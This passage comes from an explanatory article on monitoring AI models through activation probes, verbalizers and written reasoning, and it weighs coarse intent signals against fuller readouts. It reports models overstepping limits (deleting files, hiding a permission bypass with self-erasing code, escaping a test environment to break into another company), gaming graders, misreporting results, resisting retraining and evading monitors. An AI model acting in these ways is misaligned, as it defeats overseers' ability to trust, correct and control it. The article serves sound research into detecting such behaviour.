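However, choosing cases near the median made sense only because half of the test conversations were high-stakes. In real traffic the median conversation would be ordinary, so a developer would have to send the cases near the alarm threshold instead. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the real setting to the training data also clearly improved the probes, and with more examples the probes outperformed even the best language model that worked from a prompt alone.

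### Attacks hidden in long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind probes built to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. This task is harder because many legitimate prompts look similar, such as a student's question about how a famous breach worked or a programmer's request to check code for weaknesses.

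The main difficulty was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, but the attack prompts used for training had fewer than 10,000. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much because their activations did not fit in the processors' memory. The researchers therefore looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

A standard linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 3, and every other token scores −1. In a 200-token prompt, the average is 1, which is above a threshold of zero. If someone pastes the same request into 900,000 tokens of code, the average is −0.9996, compared with −1 for the code alone.

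An attention probe tries to avoid this by learning how much weight each token deserves:

score = (Σ wⱼvⱼ) / (Σ wⱼ), with wⱼ = exp(aⱼ)

Here vⱼ measures how harmful token j looks, and aⱼ how much attention it should get. Suppose ten informative tokens have an aⱼ of 8 and all the others have 0, so that each of the ten has about 3,000 times the weight of any other token. In a 1,000-token prompt, the ten together receive 97 percent of the weight, but in a 900,000-token prompt they receive only 3 percent.

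The researchers' first solution, MultiMax, uses only the highest-scoring token. (The full version has several sets of weights, called heads, and adds up the highest score from each.) Harmless text can no longer dilute the signal, but every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If an ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, and tokens are independent, a harmless prompt triggers an alarm 0.1 percent of the time at 1,000 tokens and 59 percent of the time at 900,000 tokens.

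Their other solution takes a weighted average of the token scores in each window of ten neighbouring tokens, then uses the highest average. This makes a single odd token matter less than a suspicious phrase. With equal weights, a stray token that scores 6 among nine that score −1 gives a window score of −0.3. A phrase with six tokens at 4 and four at −1 gives 2.0, although its highest token score is lower.

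The table shows error rates. The jailbreaks are publicly known tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, and the disguised attacks are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
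| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, switched to MultiMax after training | 0.0% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The windows solved the length problem without any long training prompts, though the probe still missed more than 40% of the attacks that had been rewritten to disguise them. The MultiMax version caught nearly all of these attacks, but it flagged almost half of the harmless long prompts, so it would be unusable on long prompts. Other versions of MultiMax had fewer false alarms, and no detector was best on every test.

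Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to try about 2,500 probe designs. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. In the designs they kept, it had rediscovered something like MultiMax, and the final design performed about as well as the ten-token windows.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

The window probe falsely flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts and Gemini 2.5 Flash falsely flagged 0.3 percent. Both missed 8.6 percent of short attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, about 1.3 percent of the probe's alarms and 3 percent of Flash's would be real, so neither monitor's alarms are reliable enough to justify punishing a user without a further check.

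Google's system accepts prompts that score below a lower threshold on the probe, flags those above an upper threshold and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8 percent of prompts to Flash, one such model, produced fewer errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, on a measure that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. A combination could beat Flash at as little as one-fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error were wide, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

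This arrangement never rechecks the prompts with the highest probe scores, so any false alarms among them remain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the developer's report on the new models' abilities and risks, describes a different arrangement. A probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic for cyber misuse and passes whatever it flags to a separate language model, which combines the probe's result with its own to decide whether to block the conversation. This is closer to the two checks in the arithmetic above.

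In a test where the model had to write working exploits for known flaws in Google's Chrome browser, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Every attempt was openly offensive, so the test could not measure false alarms. The flag came after 27 turns on average, and an agent may have done a lot of work by then.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what an alarm does to the user. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guesses that Fable 5's safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and AI development together interrupt about 5 percent of an ordinary user's queries. If only one query in 10,000 were seriously malicious, at most one alarm in 500 would involve a seriously malicious query. Anthropic can tolerate this partly because it blocks some legitimate but risky work on purpose, and partly because an alarm usually just sends the request to an older model,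 Claude Opus 4.8.

Like Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests, Google's probes are applied only to the user's prompt, so their success is weak evidence that probes can detect a model's own motives. The evidence of misuse is in the text itself, which is why Flash could do about as well as the probes.

### Watching a model during training

Developers have begun to use similar methods to monitor models' own behavior, mostly during training and testing. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that an internal signal accompanies cheating by AI agents and that probes can detect it in real time. Anthropic's system cards describe this monitoring in more detail.

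For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic chose sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress. It sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a feature's peak activity was above the 99th percentile of a reference set. This rule flags about 1 percent of ordinary transcripts for each feature even if nothing is wrong, so the method relied mostly on a second check by Claude. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, discarded those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and left the most worrying for people to review.

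One alarm came from a feature for strategic manipulation that became active as the model searched its file system for its grading criteria, which it found. In another transcript, a feature for guilt was active while the model emptied files that it had no tool to delete.

A separate investigation shows why such readings need interpretation. When a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission into a script, the model planned to leave a gap where the user could add it. Features for secrecy and policy violation became active, but a verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. The features reflected that the model was getting around a check, and their activity did not show guilty intent.

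High activity in a feature can be an ambiguous warning, because it could precede either a harmful act or a refusal. In a transcript where the model searched a computer's memory for passwords, strongly amplifying a feature for unsafe code made it stop, usually because it refused to continue. Suppressing the same feature also reduced the searching, because the model no longer considered that approach.

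Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of Mythos 5's post-training. A version of Claude then investigated the worst transcripts with a natural language autoencoder. The table lists five of the published cases.

| Probe that raised the alarm | What the model did | What the autoencoder's text suggested |
|---|---|---|
| "Feeling bored" | Used a reference solution from a project's history without telling the user | Making the choice look like good engineering to a grader |
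| "Feeling resigned" | Stopped a long optimisation session | Tiredness and a growing risk of mistakes |
| "Feeling anxious" | Accepted a furious writer's criticism | Seeing the writer as abusive |
| "Instruction violation" | Gave up an exhaustive search after one step | Running out of tokens, although 2.43 million were left |
| "Monitoring sensitivity" | Refused to continue a harmful text | Suspecting a test |

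The probes found unusual transcripts, but their labels often didn't identify the problem. For example, a boredom probe flagged cheating, which Anthropic calls unexpected. The autoencoder's text gave an explanation in each case, but Anthropic does not treat such text as a reliable record of the model's thoughts. In another transcript, the model declined to consent to retraining and promised not to sabotage anything, while the autoencoder described it as "weighing sabotage". The model had just written the word "sabotage", so the description may only echo the conversation.

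Anthropic checked one finding with both methods. The autoencoder suggested that the model often thought about how it would be graded in coding exercises, without writing this down, and linear probes supported this. Most of this awareness seemed passive. Signs that the model was exploiting the grader appeared almost only in exercises Anthropic had already classified as easy to exploit.

The company never used probe scores directly as a training signal, although it sometimes fixed problems in the training that the probes had revealed.

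More recent readings are harder to interpret. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a judge model used internal readings to score test transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2. It found that awareness of being tested had influenced a concrete choice in 43 percent of them, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour. The percentage doesn't distinguish between a model that behaves better than usual because it suspects a test, which would make the safety results too optimistic, and one that mentions its suspicion and carries on.

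### Calm before a destructive action

Emotion vectors gave the least expected result. Anthropic collected real coding sessions in which an early version of Mythos Preview had taken a hard-to-reverse action without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. The researchers cut off each session just before the destructive step and had the model continue it many times under different steering.

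Steering the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it think less before acting and do more damage, while steering it towards frustration or paranoia made it stop to think and do less damage. Even without steering, pleasant emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think. A monitor that treats distress as the warning sign would therefore track the wrong emotions before a reckless deletion. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, steering towards "calm" had reduced blackmail and cheating.

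Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out that the Mythos Preview card also contains the opposite pattern. The "desperate" vector became more active while the model was failing at a task, then dropped once the model found a shortcut, even an illegitimate one. Peiris suggests that the vectors track situations rather than emotions. People use words like "desperate" for having no way forward and pleasant words for having a clear plan. Steering towards "perfectionist", a personality trait rather than an emotion, reduced destructive actions, as steering towards paranoia did. This fits the idea that both put the model in a situation that calls for care.

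Some of Peiris's evidence is weaker. In one case, vectors for hope and satisfaction became more active as the model presented a wrong proof, which Peiris considers odd if the vectors represent emotions. But people are also satisfied with wrong answers they believe.

The two explanations differ on the cases that matter most to an overseer. In one case, Mythos Preview hid a way around its permissions with code that erased itself. In another, it widened a margin of error so that its result would not look suspicious. Features for concealment were active in these episodes, but the card reports no emotion readings for them. If the emotion vectors were flat while the model was concealing its actions, a monitor built on them would miss the behaviour it was meant to catch.

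Limited evidence suggests that monitors based on emotion vectors might miss a good deal. The ten emotion vectors closest to the feature for unsafe code all represent unpleasant, intense emotions, but even the closest has a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature. This means that less than 2 percent of the feature (0.13 squared) lies along that emotion's direction. Anthropic could compute the same figure for the concealment features without running new experiments.

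## Should oversight target intent signals or full content?

Overseers can't examine everything a model does in detail. They can run detectors that use little compute to flag a coarse state such as deceptive intent, or use more compute for readouts that describe what the model represents. Researchers disagree about which to rely on, and some doubt that anyone can yet show that either method detects intent.

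### The case for coarse signals

A probe takes little enough compute to run on every conversation, and nobody has to understand the rest of the model to use it. Researchers can also test it on labelled examples to measure how often it fails on them, though they may not know how often it fails on other examples.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which Neel Nanda wrote with seven colleagues, supports part of this argument. Interpretability is the study of how models work internally. Nanda's team gave up its goal of completely reverse-engineering networks, partly because most existing techniques work poorly on large models that act as agents and reason at length. The team now advises researchers to choose a measurable task and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering and probes.

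Its main example is a problem Anthropic had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0 percent because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The team only partly understood what was happening inside the model.

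The example shows that a crude direction can be useful, but monitoring is harder. Lindsey's team needed the steering to change behaviour across a set of tests, whereas a monitor has to be right about individual conversations. It is also hard to know how much of the 8 percent the steering revealed and how much it caused. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty.

Nanda argues for simple methods, but these need not have coarse targets. His team's list includes reading a model's written reasoning, which is full of specific content. Google DeepMind's companion post on research priorities comes closer to favouring coarse targets. It recommends probes, which take little compute, as a first layer of defence against scheming, deception and sabotage.

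Labels also improve accuracy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried to detect harmful text without labelled examples. They chose individual neurons, the units inside a model's layers, by looking at what activated each one and what it contributed to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An overseer who can label examples of what they are looking for should therefore usually train a classifier.

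### The case for fuller readouts

Often the overseer doesn't know what to look for. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their verbalizer to trace a fault in which English prompts had untranslated Russian answers. Nobody would have trained a probe for that fault.

An alarm without a reason is also hard to act on. Google DeepMind gives the example of a model that introduces a security flaw into important monitoring code. If the model was scheming, the developer should raise the alarm and look for the same motive elsewhere. If it was confused, the developer only needs to fix the flaw and take ordinary precautions. Even a perfect yes-or-no alarm gives at most one bit of information, but identifying which of eight equally likely causes is responsible takes three bits. The developer may also have to convince other people before taking a major step such as withdrawing the model, and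 a high probe score is unlikely to persuade them.

Investigators can treat verbalizers' explanations as leads to check by other means, as they did with the Russian answers. If they had to take the explanations on trust, the explanations could be worse than none, because verbalizers get most specific facts wrong. Google DeepMind similarly regards interpretability as good at suggesting explanations but weak at giving complete or precise ones. It therefore wants researchers to gather evidence about particular incidents instead of trying to prove that a model is safe. On this view, a readout can help show that a model misbehaved, but the absence of anything suspicious in it doesn't rule out misbehavior.

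Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from the most ambitious version of this position, its long-term programme of fully understanding what networks compute. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include both monitoring, to detect misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, and explanation, to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

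OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers of monitoring for the company's internal traffic, in order: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People then respond to the findings. As in the staged systems at Google and Anthropic, the coarse signal is only needed to select traffic for the more compute-intensive methods.

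A developer can investigate random sessions that raised no alarm to look for problems the probes missed, but finding rare problems requires a large sample. If one session in 10,000 contains an undetected problem, the developer has to examine about 30,000 sessions to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one with a problem. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among the ways it evaluates its system.

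### Why true deception is hard to label

Smith and colleagues, including Nanda, are sceptical of both approaches. The shortage of reliably labelled examples of strategic deception affects verbalizers as well as probes. If a verbalizer's description mentions a plan to mislead, someone still has to check whether the model had one.

People usually infer an animal's beliefs from what it does and what it wants. A dog that wants food and searches the kitchen probably believes there is food there. This works because animals' wants are fairly predictable. With a language model, researchers are unsure of both the beliefs and the goals, so the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two.

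A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. After prompts from MASK, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. The false claim to be Qwen may have been sincere, to the extent that a model can be sincere, while the MASK answers look more like acting. A researcher who labelled both as lies because they contradict what Gemini normally says would train a detector on two different things.

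In another example, from an early version of a dataset for Liars' Bench, a user asks a multiple-choice biology question, says the right answer will help to make a weapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. An attempt to fool the user would be unlikely to include that explanation. Smith and colleagues think the response was probably an attempt to refuse while following the format instruction, though they allow that it may have been a poor attempt at deception.

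To get around this problem, researchers could try to detect knowing falsehoods and leave intent aside. Examples of these are easier to produce than examples of strategic deception, but researchers still need to know what the model believes to label them. They could also train a model to hold a particular false belief, so that they know what it believes. They would then have to check that the training had worked, using the same uncertain methods as for any other belief. Checking would be harder if they had also trained the model to hide the belief.

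Written reasoning provides better labels, since there is little doubt about a model's intent when it writes that it intends to deceive. But this method labels all unwritten deception as honest. A detector that does well on these labels may have learned only to recognise talk of deception, and it would then miss the unwritten deception that an overseer most needs it to catch.

Smith and colleagues don't rule out that detectors trained on simple lies will also work on strategic ones, but they point out that nobody can currently demonstrate this, and that a developer would want a demonstration before halting a deployment. They also warn that good labels might not be enough. A chess program can often play a certain kind of attack without any internal feature for that attack, because its search produces each move separately. If a model's deception arose in this way, a probe might have nothing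 consistent to find.

Establishing intent seems unnecessary for most everyday monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. This covers mistakes and unauthorised actions as well as hidden strategies, and researchers can often label the first two by checking what happened. Smith and colleagues themselves are optimistic about studying agents that cheat on realistic tasks, even where the cheating is a habit with no plan behind it. But intent matters when a developer has to decide whether a model that has misled people once will do so again in different circumstances, because that depends on why it misled them.

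### A false report

Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to test a new version of a program and report what percentage of the tests it passes. The log shows 81 percent, but the agent reports 91 percent. The agent may have misread the log. Training may have left it with a habit of reporting good results, with no thought of the reader. Or it may have known the right figure and wanted the developer to believe the wrong one.

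A valence reading would do little to distinguish a mistake from a lie. An agent that has misread the log has no reason to be in an unpleasant state, and neither does one that is comfortable with lying. Frustration after a long series of failed tests could precede either a mistake or a lie. A guilt reading may respond to the text rather than to the agent's state, though it sounds more relevant than valence. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, reports that a feature for guilt responded to words such as "dishonest".

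A deception probe could provide some evidence of whether a false report is a lie. Suppose one false report in ten is a lie, and the probe flags 60 percent of the lies and 20 percent of the other false reports. A flag then raises the chance that a report is a lie from 10 to 25 percent, which justifies a closer look but not an accusation. This calculation requires measuring both rates on false reports whose causes are known, and researchers lack reports labeled that way. A probe for whether the agent represented the figure 81 when it wrote 91 would be more useful, because a lie, unlike a misreading, requires knowing the right answer.

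A text readout might suggest a motive, for instance that the agent was inflating the result so that a reviewer would approve the release. The developer could test this by running the same verbalizer on accurate reports. If the reviewer's approval appeared in the readouts for 35 of 100 false reports and 30 of 100 accurate ones, its appearance would be almost no evidence of that motive.

The agent's written reasoning could settle the question if the agent wrote that the log showed 81 but that 91 would look better. If it wrote "the log shows 91", a misreading would be more likely, though not certain, since written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. If the reasoning didn't mention the figure, the developer would learn very little from it.

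An experiment that varies the agent's circumstances is more informative than any of these readings. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines to go outside as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit and isn't trying to influence what the owner believes. The developer could run a similar test by restarting the agent many times from just before it read the log, changing one thing each time.

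| Explanation | The right figure is easier to read | The agent knows that the developer has the log |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Fewer false reports | Little change |
| Habit of reporting good results | Little change | Little change |
| Lie meant for the developer | Little change | Fewer false reports |

Fifty runs of each version would be enough to detect a drop from 30 false reports to 10, but not a drop from 30 to 26. The results could still be misleading. An agent that knows the developer has the log might read it more carefully, which would also reduce honest mistakes, so the developer should also record whether the agent goes back to check. The new wording might also make the agent suspect it is being tested. Finally, the runs would show what the agent tends to do, which may not be what it did the first time.

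The agent's next actions may be the best evidence of its intent. If it reports that 91 percent of tests passed, then starts repairing the failed tests and lists enough of them to imply a pass rate of 81 percent, it knew the right figure. Smith and colleagues regard this kind of contradiction between words and actions as the most convincing sign of deceptive intent, and point out that researchers cannot observe it in a model that only converses.

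In this case, the coarse signals are mainly useful for choosing which of many reports to investigate. To tell a mistake from a lie, the developer needs specific content, namely whether the agent knew the figure was 81. Telling a lie from a habit also requires knowing what the agent would have done if lying had been pointless.

### Training against a readout

A developer with a good lie detector may want to use it in training, by reducing the model's reward whenever the detector flags a lie. The model can then get more reward by lying less, or by lying in ways the detector misses. A 2025 paper by Cundy and Gleave, which Smith and colleagues cite, has both outcomes in its title: *Preference learning with lie detectors can induce honesty or evasion*.

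A drop in alarms could mean that the model lies less or that the detector misses more lies. Suppose that before training, 100 of every 1,000 reports are lies and the detector catches 80 of them. After training, it catches only 5. The model may now lie about 6 times in 1,000, with the detector working as well as before, or it may still lie 100 times, with the detector nearly useless. To find out, the developer could check a random sample of 200 reports against the logs, which should turn up about 1 lie in the first case and 20 in the second. But this works only for statements that somebody can check. There is no log of a model's private aims, so if training spoiled the detector for those, the developer would have no way to notice.

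A richer readout has the same problem. Reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward, so something has to convert the verbalizer's text into a score, which the model then learns to improve. The safest course is to exclude at least one readout from training, as Anthropic says it does with its probe scores.

Using a detector to choose between models carries less risk than training a model against it. A developer who picks whichever of eight candidate models triggers the fewest alarms applies at most three bits of selection (log₂ 8), whereas reinforcement learning may adjust a model's weights thousands of times in response to the detector. The selection would still add up if repeated over many generations of models.

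Training can also use a model's internals without rewarding a low score. Google DeepMind describes one method that removes unwanted concepts from the activations during fine-tuning, so the model has to learn a solution that doesn't use them. Another adds the unwanted concept during training and leaves it out afterwards, so the model doesn't need to learn it. The company expects that enough training pressure would break any such method. It is most hopeful about cases where the model could learn either of two solutions and needs only a nudge towards the better one. It also notes that improving the training data is often a strong alternative.

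### Written reasoning in late 2026

Reading a model's written reasoning is the main alternative to reading its activations. It can reveal both an aim and the specific facts behind it, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that OpenAI later concluded that its current monitor of written reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, but it suggests that the agents' written reasoning contained plenty of warning.

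Models may not keep writing down their intentions. In late 2025, Smith and colleagues reported that models reliably did so when they deceived strategically, and struggled to carry out complicated plans otherwise. A year later, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes new research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. Models can sometimes evade monitors of either kind.

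Training can damage written reasoning just as it can damage a probe. This can happen by accident if part of the process rewards reasoning that looks a certain way. Google DeepMind also thinks developers will probably move eventually to models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, because the lists can carry much more information than tokens. There would then be no written reasoning to monitor, and the company suggests that interpretability researchers work on translating the numbers back into language. Verbalizers are an early attempt at this. If written reasoning becomes less informative, the case for fuller readouts will become stronger, even if verbalizers aren't accurate enough by then.

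For now, Lindsey treats the decline as a reason to improve and deploy methods that read activations, which can supplement written reasoning while it is still useful. These methods can't be used on a model that nobody has kept. Researchers from the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July break-in, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. According to Henry, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.
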